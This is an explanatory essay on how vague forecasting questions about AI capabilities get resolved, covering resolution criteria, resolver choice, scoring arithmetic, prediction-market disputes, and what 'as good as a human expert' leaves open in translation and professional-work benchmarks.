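# How to resolve vague forecasting questions about AI capabilities: judges, panels, arbitration and staked disputes

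## How forecasting questions are resolved, and how their wording fails

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability, knowing that someone will later establish the answer and judge their forecasts by it. Websites run such questions on elections, wars, prices and technology, some for points and some for money. Many concern artificial intelligence, and a good number of those depend on vague phrases such as "as good as a human expert" or "general AI". When the date arrives, someone has to rule on whether the thing happened. This ruling is the question's *resolution*, and it determines the scores or money that forecasters receive. The *resolver* is whoever gives the ruling, which may be a person, a panel, a body of voters or a computer program.

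The answer to a question about whether a machine matches an expert may depend as much on who resolves it as on what the machine can do. The choice of resolver hardly matters for a question about the closing price of oil, because anyone can look up the number.

### The life of a question

A question starts as a draft with a headline and *resolution criteria*, the written rules for what counts as yes or no and which sources will be used to decide. Metaculus, a large forecasting site where people state probabilities rather than bet, compares these criteria to a legal contract because they set out how forecasters agree to be scored. Volunteer moderators read each public proposal and send weak ones back. The background material on a question's page only gives context, and the criteria take precedence if the two conflict.

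Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* define three dates for each question. People can forecast from the open date, and after that the site strongly discourages any change to the text because some people have already made forecasts based on the old wording. Nobody can revise a forecast after the close date. The resolution date, which is often a guess, is the day by which the event should have happened or failed to happen. While a question is open, administrators may issue a *clarification*, a statement of how they will read the criteria. They do this most readily when the question is new, or when the clarification adds detail without changing the meaning. A late change of meaning can ruin the score of someone who read the original carefully.

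On a prediction market, people trade shares in an outcome. A "yes" share typically pays one dollar if the question resolves yes and nothing if it resolves no, so a price of 45 cents is roughly a forecast of 45%. On a forecasting site, people enter probabilities directly, and the site scores them after the question resolves. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 45% scores 0.3025 if the question resolves yes and 0.2025 if it resolves no. The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

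*Annulment* here means closing a question without an answer, so that no forecasts are scored or the market undoes the trades. The term covers two Metaculus labels. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are too unclear, and since April 2023 it has marked a question "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. Annulment spares forecasters an arbitrary result but wastes the work they put in.

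Annulment can also distort forecasts. Metaculus warns against questions with a clear route to yes and none to no. For example, a question might ask whether some laboratory is hiding a far more capable system, with published proof as the condition for yes and nothing that would establish no. Realistically, the question can only resolve yes or be annulled. A forecaster who cares about the score should then answer close to 100%, however unlikely the hidden system is, because the forecast is scored only if the question resolves yes.

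Forecasting sites differ most in who resolves a question. On Metaculus, only the administrators can resolve a public question. On Manifold, a play-money market, the question's author normally resolves it. Kalshi, a regulated American real-money exchange, resolves its own contracts. Polymarket, a real-money market built on a blockchain, lets outsiders propose an answer if they put down a deposit, and sends contested answers to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA.

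### Ambiguity, vagueness and misalignment

Metaculus asks question writers to check their drafts with the clairvoyance test, which it credits to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist known for his studies of forecasters. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future could say definitively whether its criteria were met. The guidelines give "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a question that fails. A question about whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its makers did not supply also fails. Questions can go wrong in several ways, which need very different remedies.

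A question is *ambiguous* when its text has several readings, each of which can be precise. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100. Towards the end of 2021, it was unclear whether the dish had to be on a menu as the year closed or whether a few months at any earlier time would count. It was also unclear whether one candidate, a company's test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away, was a restaurant or was selling anything. One more sentence in the 2016 terms could have settled most of these points. The two bettors appointed an arbiter, who remained unsure of the ruling after giving it.

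*Vagueness* is harder to fix with an extra sentence. A vague term may have a single agreed reading and still produce *borderline cases*, outcomes that informed people classify differently although they agree on every fact. Early in 2026, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi argued over whether Cardi B had given a "performance" at the Super Bowl, where she danced onstage. According to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), Polymarket ruled that she had performed, while Kalshi avoided the question and in effect gave refunds. Even a clairvoyant's complete description of the show would not have settled the question. An author can set a threshold, such as thirty seconds of singing, but that replaces the everyday word with something narrower, which may not be what people wanted to know.

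*Misalignment* occurs when a question's wording is clear but misses what the asker cared about. The standard example comes from Tradesports, a betting exchange that offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile beyond its own airspace by a set date. The rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm the launch. North Korea launched a missile, but the department would not give the required confirmation, saying the specifics were an intelligence matter. Tradesports said it had tried repeatedly to get confirmation and that traders had a duty to know the rules, and it resolved the contract as no.

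That contract passes the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant would have seen that a missile was launched and that the Pentagon hadn't confirmed it, and would have answered no. So the test is good at catching vague and ambiguous drafts but nearly useless for catching misaligned ones. The drafting wasn't foolish, since official American confirmation normally accompanies a launch, and most people writing the contract would have thought the clause a sensible precaution.

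### The price of a precise text

The missile clause made resolution depend on one statement from one source so that the exchange would not have to weigh newspaper reports or argue about whether a failed launch counted. Such tight wording reduces the risk of error by the resolver, but also leaves less room to follow the question's purpose when something happens that its author did not foresee.

A misaligned question can mislead people who read the forecast or lose traders money, depending on whether the traders notice the problem. In an invented example, a launch had a 60% chance of happening, and the Pentagon had a 50% chance of confirming it if it did. The contract was then worth 30 cents. If traders had studied the clause, the price would have been near 30 cents, and a diplomat who used it to estimate the danger of a launch would have got half the true figure. If traders had overlooked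 the clause, the price would have been near 60 cents, which would have given the diplomat the right figure, but those who bought at that price would have paid twice what the contract was worth.

A looser rule, "according to a consensus of credible reporting", would have produced a yes. But the exchange would then have had to decide which outlets are credible and how many make a consensus, and it could have made mistakes or shown favouritism in each decision. Metaculus asks for criteria that leave little room for discretion, for the sake of fairness. If two people read the same criteria carefully but understand the question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the average of their forecasts will not mean much.

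That reasoning is strong for questions about official statistics and weaker for questions about capabilities that nobody has yet seen. Rigid wording does not help much when the author cannot foresee how the outcome may depart from it. A loosely worded question and a trusted resolver can then serve the asker better, and forecasters may lose little if they can tell how the resolver will decide. If the question's purpose is obvious and the resolver is reliable, they can simply forecast based on that purpose. Loose wording is also easier to justify over longer time horizons, since organisations change their methods, stop publishing, or close. People disagree about how far a resolver may favour a question's purpose over its wording, most sharply when one person judges alone.

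### Forecasting the ruling

A forecaster facing a vague question needs two estimates, one about the world and one about the resolver. Take a question of the form "Will an AI system be as good as a human expert at this task by the end of next year?" Suppose a forecaster judges that there is a 30% chance of a result that everyone would call a yes, a 40% chance of a result that everyone would call a no, and a 30% chance of a borderline case. Write *y* for the chance of a clear yes, *b* for the chance of a borderline case, and *q* for the share of borderline cases in which the resolver would say yes. The chance of a yes ruling is then

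P(yes) = *y* + *b* × *q*

Suppose a question has a 30% chance of a clear yes and a 30% chance of a borderline outcome. If the resolver says yes to half the borderline cases, the right forecast is 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 45%. It rises to 54% if the resolver says yes to 80% of them and falls to 36% if the resolver says yes to only 20%. Forecasters who agree on every technical point could therefore end up 18 percentage points apart because they disagree about how strict the resolver is.

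The same arithmetic makes a published forecast hard for outsiders to interpret. A forecast of 45% is consistent with both the case just described and one with no borderline outcomes and a 45% chance of clear success. If the resolver then announced that all borderline outcomes would count as yes, the right forecast in the first case would rise from 45% to 60% without any news about AI capabilities.

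If a resolver annuls every borderline case, only the clear cases are scored, and the right forecast becomes 30 out of 70, about 43%. If the resolver annuls a share *a* of the borderline cases and resolves a share *q* of them as yes, the right forecast is (*y* + *b* × *q*) / (1 − *b* × *a*).

Ignoring how the resolver will rule hurts a forecaster's score. On the Brier score, someone who forecasts *p* when the true chance of a yes ruling is P can expect a penalty of P(1 − P) + (*p* − P)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second comes from being wrong about P. Suppose a forecaster has the technology exactly right but counts every borderline case as a no, and so answers 30%, while the resolver is generous and P is 54%. The expected penalty is 0.248 + 0.058, or about 0.306, which is worse than the 0.250 that someone who knows nothing can expect from answering 50% to everything.

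Ambiguous wording has also caused disputes in real-money markets. In June 2026 Polymarket had contracts open on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal", and the rules excluded temporary ceasefires. The two governments then agreed on a memorandum that gave both sides of the bet a case. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that it declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations but also committed the parties to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Trading continued during the dispute, and The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026) observed that the price by then reflected what traders thought the token holders would decide, rather than what had happened between Washington and Tehran.

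The ruling was yes, and one trader, whom Ynetnews calls B., lost 100,000 shekels. B. had reasoned that no permanent peace was possible before the two countries dealt with the nuclear issue. He or she held the position when selling would still have saved 80% of the money, trusting that Polymarket would not let the contract close as a yes. This was a respectable view about the Middle East, and Ynetnews reported further attacks by both sides after the ruling, but it led B. to a very poor estimate of *q*. Losing traders also complained that the formal signing came on 17 June, two days after the deadline of the largest disputed contract. The rules allowed public confirmation by both governments in place of a signature, so traders also had to forecast whether the statements made by 15 June would count as confirmation.

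Another Polymarket contract from the same conflict, on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026, appears in the research literature as a case of traders being unsure how a resolver would apply the criteria. It drew $269 million in trading. In early April, American special forces entered Iran to rescue the crew of a downed F-15E fighter. The rules, as preserved in Orrery's *US forces enter Iran by April 30?*, required military personnel to enter Iran's land territory deliberately and for operational purposes. They expressly included special forces, gave "humanitarian" as an example of a purpose, and excluded pilots who were shot down. The yes side had much the better argument under those rules, and the contract resolved yes, though traders disputed the ruling twice before it became final. The Week's *Amid US-Iran stalemate, $269 million question divides Polymarket* (2026) reports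 an objection from Jan Czarnocki, a Swiss lawyer who had bet on no. He said the contract existed to measure the odds of serious military intervention, "boots on the ground" or something close to it. His complaint is more about misalignment than vagueness, since the wording covered the rescue well enough but many people had been reading the price as the probability of an invasion.

In *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, Nechepurenko (2026) treats this contract as an example of "resolution-criteria uncertainty", which he distinguishes from ordinary error about events and from insider trading. The distinction is sound, but his price evidence for it is doubtful. His companion paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026), reports an average "yes" price of 26 cents on 3 April, the day of the rescue, 17 cents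 on 4 April and 1.5 cents on 5 April. He concludes that the market had settled on "no" before the vote overturned it. However, *$134M Ground Entry Contract in Disputed Final Review After Rescue Mission*, a market summary written by an AI trading assistant, Fi, and dated 5 April, put "yes" at 99.9%. The two figures for that day add up to about a dollar, which suggests that the paper tracked the price of "no" shares by mistake. If so, the vote did not overturn a market consensus, and most traders had read the rules correctly within two days.

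The case is informative under either interpretation. On 4 April, after the rescue, the side that the market expected to lose still traded at an average of 17 cents. Part of that price may have reflected news still coming in, and part probably reflected the chance that the resolver would see the matter differently.

Nechepurenko also argues that vague questions make track records less reliable for identifying good forecasters. To separate skill from luck, Gomez-Cram and colleagues use a statistical test that replays each trader's history thousands of times with the direction of the bets shuffled. Nechepurenko argues that, applied to the Iran contract, this test would count traders who bought "no" as unskilled, even though they had misjudged a criterion rather than a military event. A record built on vague questions reflects both knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the resolver, and the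 score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What to ask of a procedure

If forecasts of vague questions are partly forecasts of rulings, then much depends on how the ruling comes about. Two tests matter most.

*Resistance to manipulation* is how hard it is for people with a stake in the answer to get the ruling they want by illegitimate means. They may use bribes, pressure or votes to sway the resolver, or try to influence the sources that the criteria name. They may also change the world just enough to meet the wording of the criteria. For example, someone with money on the cultured-meat bet could have paid a restaurant to offer one dish through December. People have more reason to attempt manipulation when more money is at stake.

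*Interpretive drift* is a change in how people understand a question's wording after the question opens. *Resistance to interpretive drift* is the degree to which the wording still means, on the day of the ruling, what a careful reader first took it to mean. Drift can happen without dishonesty. After three years with a technology, people may expect more of "expert" performance than they did at the start, and a resolver who shares the new expectation will apply it to forecasts made under the old one.

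Effort, speed and predictability also matter. Metaculus has had a policy of rejecting questions that would take an administrator more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the effort. This rules out any serious trial of an AI system against human experts for all but a few questions. Until a question is resolved, traders' money stays tied up and forecasters get no feedback. Predictability is how well forecasters can estimate *q* in advance. A resolver can be perfectly predictable without being right, for example by saying no to every borderline case without looking at the evidence.

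## What "as good as" leaves undecided about an AI system

Before ruling on whether an AI system is "as good as a human expert", a resolver must choose the humans and tasks for the comparison, decide whether ordinary quality or bad failures matter more, and pick a test of equality. The answer can also depend on how much money and help the AI system gets, and on whether anyone has to demonstrate the ability in public. Even forecasters who understand the technology well will misjudge *q*, the share of borderline cases that the resolver counts as yes, if they guess wrong about these choices.

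### The translation question

Suppose a forecasting site asks, "Will an AI system be as good as a professional literary translator by 31 December 2027?" The resolution criteria add nothing to the headline. By that date, the only good evidence is one study, and everybody accepts its figures. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The researchers tested 200 passages from novels, but no full novel. They showed readers an AI translation and a human translation of each passage without saying which was which. When the human translator was an average professional, readers preferred the AI's version in 104 passages and the human's in 96. The AI made serious errors, such as reversing the meaning of a sentence, in 9 passages, and the professional made them in 3. When the researchers used top translators instead, readers preferred the human's version in 130 of the 200 passages.

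| Reading of "as good as" | Invented evidence | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Readers choose the AI at least as often as an average professional | 104 to 96 | Yes |
| Readers choose the AI at least as often as a top translator | 70 to 130 | No |
| The AI makes serious errors no more often than an average professional | 9 to 3 | No |
| The study finds no statistically significant preference between the AI and an average professional | 52% for the AI | Yes |
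| The study rules out a true preference for the AI below 45% | The plausible range starts at about 45% | Too close to call |
| Someone has shown that an AI can translate a whole novel this well | No test | No |
| An AI system exists that could do it | No test | Unknown |

A resolver could defend either answer without getting a fact wrong.

### Which humans

The word "professional" at least rules out comparing the AI with an average adult. An average adult can't translate a Polish novel, so outperforming one shows very little. Broad samples make more sense for general abilities, for which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI.

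*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) attributes contradictory headlines about AI and humans partly to the choice of which people AI is compared with. It notes that specialists average about 70% on one set of PhD-level science questions, while leading models score 85% to 88%. On some tests of AI agents, however, the best systems reach only 50% to 70% of human performance. The two results involve different tasks and different groups of people.

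Whether an AI system counts as "as good as" a professional can depend on which professional it is compared with. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. They judged that the review by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, matched or beat the worst human's in 73.4% of cases and the best human's in 48.6%. If the pass mark were half, the model would pass easily against the worst reviewer and narrowly fail against the best. The best reviewer is also a stricter standard than it sounds, because the scientists chose that person after reading the reviews, while an editor has to choose reviewers before any reviews are written.

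Whether GPT-5.2 is as good as the best human reviewer also depends on the measure. The best human's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time, against 86.2% for GPT-5.2. But Kim and colleagues found that 60.0% of the model's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2% of the human's. Both measures are shares of what each reviewer wrote. The study limited the AI to five criticisms per paper and set no limit for the humans, and the best humans received about twice as many top ratings in total, 544 to 259. An author who wants a short list of serious problems might therefore choose the model, while one who wants as many real problems as possible would choose the human, at least under those limits.

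### Which tasks, and how much of each

Translation researchers argued over what "as good as" a human means in 2018, when Microsoft announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. Hassan, Aue and colleagues reported the result in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018). They had bilingual raters score translations one sentence at a time, and warned that the result might not extend to other languages or subjects.

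Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, then gave output from the same study to professional translators. When the translators compared single sentences for faithfulness to the Chinese, they chose the human version in 86 of 189 judgments, excluding ties, which was not a statistically significant difference. When they compared whole articles, they chose the human version in 104 of 178, which was significant. In one six-sentence article, the machine had given the same app three different names, an error that can't be seen when reading one sentence at a time. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) raised two other doubts about Microsoft's result, one about the language in which the source texts were first written and one about the raters' competence in translation.

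The Microsoft system translated each sentence separately, but current systems can work with much longer texts. The closest real counterpart to the translation question is a study by Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026). Fifteen avid readers compared published English translations of 15 new French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions made by AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They read about 8,000 words of each version and said which they would rather continue. At least a day later, they compared the same text in side-by-side passages of about 300 words. They preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 whole-excerpt comparisons and 522 of 772 short-passage comparisons.

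The target language seems to matter a great deal. In a small follow-up with two books translated into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, readers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 short passages. Five readers are too few to settle the question, but a resolver who looked only at translation into English could easily reach a different answer from one who looked only at Japanese. The main study used only the openings of novels, so it didn't test whether an AI can keep a character's voice consistent for 400 pages.

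Differences between types of work can be larger still. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared two tests that both ask whether an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. In February 2026 the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing and take a professional about 7 hours on average. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, mostly with visual results such as animations and 3D models, which took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Newer models have since raised the lower score, but anyone asked that February whether AI was as good as a professional at digital work could have cited either number.

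### Ordinary quality or worst failures

Readers who see only the English can't catch most mistranslations. They may well prefer a graceful sentence that says the opposite of the original to an accurate but clumsy one. So the AI in the translation question can have a narrow lead with readers even though it made three times as many serious errors.

Suppose a novel contains 300 such passages and the error rates stay the same. The AI's version would have 13 or 14 passages with serious errors, and the average professional's would have 4 or 5. A reader might enjoy both equally, but a publisher who had promised the author a faithful translation would probably not consider them equally good, and would have to pay someone who reads both languages to find the errors.

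The real study found a similar unevenness in style. Readers highlighted wording they thought poor, and Ferstler and colleagues found that at least a tenth of the words were highlighted in 41.7% of the AI's short passages and 11.9% of the human translators'. Results also varied by book. Readers chose the AI's version in 88% of the short passages from one novel and 4% of those from another. A resolver who asks about the average book would therefore set a much easier test than one who asks whether the AI can be trusted with any book.

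### What counts as equal

Even blind preference, which seems the simplest test, needs a rule for ties. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared unlabelled work by AI models and human experts, and rated the best model's work as better than or as good as the human's in 47.6% of cases. Counting ties for the AI fits the words "as good as", but it makes 50% a lenient pass mark. An AI that tied every time would score 100%, and one that lost more often than it won could still pass.

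A more serious mistake is to treat a failure to find a difference as proof of equality. Hassan and colleagues defined human parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and the humans'. The AI in the translation question meets that definition for average professionals because the 104 to 96 split is not statistically significant. If readers had no preference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven in about six out of ten such studies.

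A confidence interval shows how little this establishes. It gives a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of studies. For a share *p* of *n* judgments, the usual approximation is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.52 and *n* = 200, this gives 0.52 ± 0.069, or roughly 45% to 59%. So the study is compatible with readers choosing the AI 59% of the time or the human 55% of the time.

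Smaller studies make parity easier to reach under this definition, which gives a developer who wants that finding a reason to run a small study. If the researchers had used only 20 passages and readers had preferred the AI in 7, the difference would still not have been statistically significant, even though the confidence interval would have run from about 14% to 56%. The 9-to-3 gap in serious errors isn't statistically significant either, so a resolver who applied the definition consistently would have to call the AI equal on errors as well.

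Something similar happened in the real translation study, where readers preferred the human version in 63% of comparisons of whole excerpts and 68% of comparisons of short passages. Only the second share differed significantly from an even split, largely because it came from 772 judgments and the first came from 30. The 95% interval for whole excerpts ran from 44% to 80%. A resolver using Microsoft's definition would have found parity for whole excerpts and a clear human advantage for short passages, even though the readers and books were the same.

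Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends a better procedure, which is to state the smallest difference that would matter and then test whether the data rule out a difference that large. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends declaring a margin before the study, computing the 95% interval for the difference, and checking whether the whole interval lies inside the margin. If it does, the result shows *equivalence*. To show *non-inferiority*, meaning that one option is not worse by more than the margin, only the lower end of the interval has to lie inside the margin. "As good as" is naturally a claim of non-inferiority, since a translator who is better than the average professional is also as good.

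Suppose the question's author had set a margin of 5 percentage points below an even split, so that the AI would pass if the interval for readers' preference lay entirely above 45%. The AI would pass by the approximation above, which puts the lower end at 45.1%, but fail by the standard exact method for small counts, which puts it just under 45%. With a margin of 10 points, it would pass by both methods. Against top translators, it would fail by both methods at either margin, because the interval runs from about 28% to 42%.

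This procedure makes forecasting harder because it puts the burden of proof on the AI. A system exactly equal to the average professional would pass the 5-point test in only about three out of ten studies of 200 passages. Raising that to eight out of ten would take nearly 800 passages per study. Forecasters need to know how large the study will be as well as how good the AI will be. If a question's author requires strict proof from small studies, many of the "no" resolutions will reflect too little evidence.

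### Help and budget

The same model can pass or fail depending on the setup used to test it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model on a test that requires it to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. The second setup also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

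Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose as both the models and the support they were given improved. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which introduced the test, reported that AI agents matched the professional on fewer than 3% of its 240 projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Brand and Burnham write that agents in the earliest runs had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, a second AI agent to criticise its drafts and a budget of up to $150. That budget still looks modest beside the roughly $600 that clients had paid the freelancers on average, so a resolver could reasonably consider the newer conditions the fairer test. But a forecaster who expected the one-hour limit to stay would have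 underestimated the score even if they had predicted the models' abilities perfectly.

The translation question leaves open whether the AI gets one prompt or a whole production process. In the study by Ferstler and colleagues, one agent wrote a style guide, another translated, and both reviewed the drafts and sent weak passages back for revision. The question also leaves open whether a human editor may correct the output. Allowing an editor might remove most of the nine serious errors, but many people would then deny that the AI had done the work. Published human translations usually go through an editor too, so banning editing only for the AI would bias the comparison against it.

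### Shown in public, or only possible

Read literally, the question "Will an AI system be as good as…" is about whether such a system will exist, but a resolver can only see demonstrations. A company might have a good enough model that it hasn't released, or a public model might be able to translate a whole novel as well as a professional, although nobody has paid readers to check. The comparison of 15 novel openings cost about $4,000, mostly in payments to readers, and comparing full novels would cost many times more.

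If the resolver requires a public demonstration, forecasters have to estimate whether anyone will run one. If the system only has to exist, the resolver has to judge its abilities without having seen them demonstrated, and companies' claims about private models become hard to accept or dismiss.

### Four kinds of question that are hard to write

The founders of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of AI researchers who volunteered to rule on difficult questions, ran into this problem too. They called questions about what someone could have done *counterfactual*, and gave an example about the board game Othello. Suppose somebody forecast in 2000 that, by 2020, a program would play Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go in this way, would very plausibly have worked for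 Othello. But the founders said nobody had bothered to build such a program, so the forecast was strictly wrong.

They suggested asking instead whether an experiment with the technology of 2020 and a stated budget would seem more than 95% likely to succeed. Forecasters would no longer have to guess which games researchers will find interesting, but the resolver's job would be harder because it would mean ruling on an experiment that never took place. The equivalent question for translation would be whether the best system of December 2027, given a whole novel and $500, would produce a version that readers liked as much as a professional's.

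*Similarity* questions arise when the test changes before the question resolves. The founders' example was Dota 2, a video game that its publisher keeps updating. If a program plays well on a new version, someone has to decide how it compares with OpenAI Five, which played an older one. Likewise, if the AI received 52% of preferences in a 2027 study of Korean novels with different readers, a resolver might have to decide whether that was progress from the 37% it received for whole excerpts in the 2026 study.

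*Definition-of-terms* questions depend on a technical phrase with no agreed limit. The founders asked what counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge", and how many rewards for intermediate steps a programmer can add before a system no longer learns "from first principles". A Metaculus question about an AI that can write a speech-transcription program "from scratch" had the same problem. Some commenters thought existing models already qualified because they can write a short script that trains a standard design on public data. The phrase could also mean the AI must invent a new design, which is far harder.

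The founders' remaining kind, *valuation* questions, covers matters that are hard to turn into an event. Their example was a research programme on how to train AI systems safely. A question writer could specify at length the experiments that would vindicate it, or simply ask how plausible a named evaluator will find it in three years. The founders thought asking the evaluator could work if the evaluator's opinion tracked something important and forecasters found it easier to study the subject than the evaluator.

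A named literary translator could read an entire AI-translated novel and weigh its errors against its prose, a judgment that can't be made from the counts in the table. But forecasters would then have to predict one person's taste. In the study by Ferstler and colleagues, two people read each book, and they preferred the same version of the whole excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books. In 28 of 30 comparisons, readers believed that the version they preferred was the human one, but they correctly identified the AI's version in only 17.

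## Replacing the vague term with a benchmark, a ranking or an announcement

An author who doesn't want a question to depend on one translator's taste can replace the vague term with something easier to check. "As good as a professional" can become a score on a named test, first place in a published ranking, or a statement by a named body. Choosing such a *stand-in* still takes judgment, but the author makes that judgment when drafting the question, before knowing whom the rule will favour, and forecasters can read the rule before they commit to a forecast.

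The argument for stand-ins assumes that the stand-in tracks the ability people care about, that it will keep doing so until the question resolves, and that nobody can influence it without also changing the ability. If so, a forecast of the stand-in is also a forecast of the ability, and forecasters hardly need to guess how a resolver will treat borderline cases. Forecasting sites have tried stand-ins for some of the vaguest terms in AI, including "general AI" and "best model", which provides some experience for testing these assumptions.

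### Bundles of tests

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters when a single, unified software system would meet four conditions, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", by convincing judges in a text conversation that it is human
- do well on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
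- match the 75th percentile of human students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. His count is looser than the question's wording, which requires one model to meet all the conditions, though a later model can presumably do whatever GPT-3 could. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a bigger obstacle, because a developer that trains on much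 of the public web would struggle to prove that it had included fewer than ten.

The Turing test condition is now the hardest to apply, because it refers to the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that nobody runs any more. hold_my_fish (2023), in *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, reconstructed the contest's format from archived pages. In the finals, each of four judges spent 25 minutes questioning each of four programs alongside a human, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The last contest, in 2019, had a very different format without judges. A resolver therefore has to decide which other tests are of the same type. Metaculus administrators have said they read the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Whether GPT-4.5 passed depends heavily on that reading.

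Even the original test was crude. If a program imitates people so well that each judge can only guess which of the two partners is human, it fools each judge half the time. Its chance of fooling at least two of the four judges, as the silver medal requires, is then 11/16, or about 69%. A perfect imitator would therefore miss the medal nearly a third of the time, yet the Metaculus question requires a system that passes "reliably".

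A related Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), depended on the prize itself. It closed in March 2025 and resolved as "Ambiguous", so the site scored no forecasts on it. The contest was last held in 2019, but the five participants' median forecast was July 2031. The 2020 question avoided this problem because it requires only a test "of the type", though that wording leaves part of the resolution to an administrator's judgment.

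Metaculus has a harder question on "general AI" rather than "weakly general AI". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces much of the text as it stood in March 2026. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car or an equivalent, and average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy for that site's traders, gives the remaining condition in full. The system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with its first answer to each.

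These criteria leave a good deal to judgment, though they look mechanical. The administrators must judge the Turing test to be well designed, and a "sufficiently similar" demonstration can replace the car. Manifold's copy can be resolved by a demonstration that meets all the criteria, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

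Manifold's copy of the criteria requires at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average, while the March 2026 text requires only the average. If Manifold copied the original accurately, someone loosened the criteria while people were forecasting on them.

Neither question had resolved by 26 October 2026. Metaculus then showed a median date of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, so forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance to dates that had already passed. Some of these forecasts may be old, and others may be bets that an existing system qualifies and that somebody will confirm it later.

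In July 2025, Metaculus had a median of 2 May 2027 for weakly general AI. Over the next fifteen months, that date slipped by four months despite rapid progress in AI. Meanwhile, the median for general AI came forward from June 2033 in October 2025 to November 2030 a year later. It would be odd if general AI had come much closer while the weaker kind had not. More likely, the date for weakly general AI now depends on when someone gets around to having an AI play an old video game and on how an administrator reads the Turing test condition.

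Bundles are prone to this because they resolve only when the last condition is met. If each of four independent conditions has an 80% chance of being met by some date, the chance that all four are met is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Progress on one test usually comes with progress on others, so the real figure would be higher. But a single unmet condition can still delay resolution, and it may not be the one that best indicates general intelligence.

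### The top of a leaderboard

Polymarket's "best AI model" markets ask about a ranking on a particular day. They resolve by the text leaderboard of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into scores on a scale like the one for chess ratings. A model that leads another by *d* points should win about this share of their contests:

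1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 10 points corresponds to 51.4% of the votes, a difference most users would never notice, but it is enough to decide a market. The August 2025 market drew $7.5 million in trading, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*.

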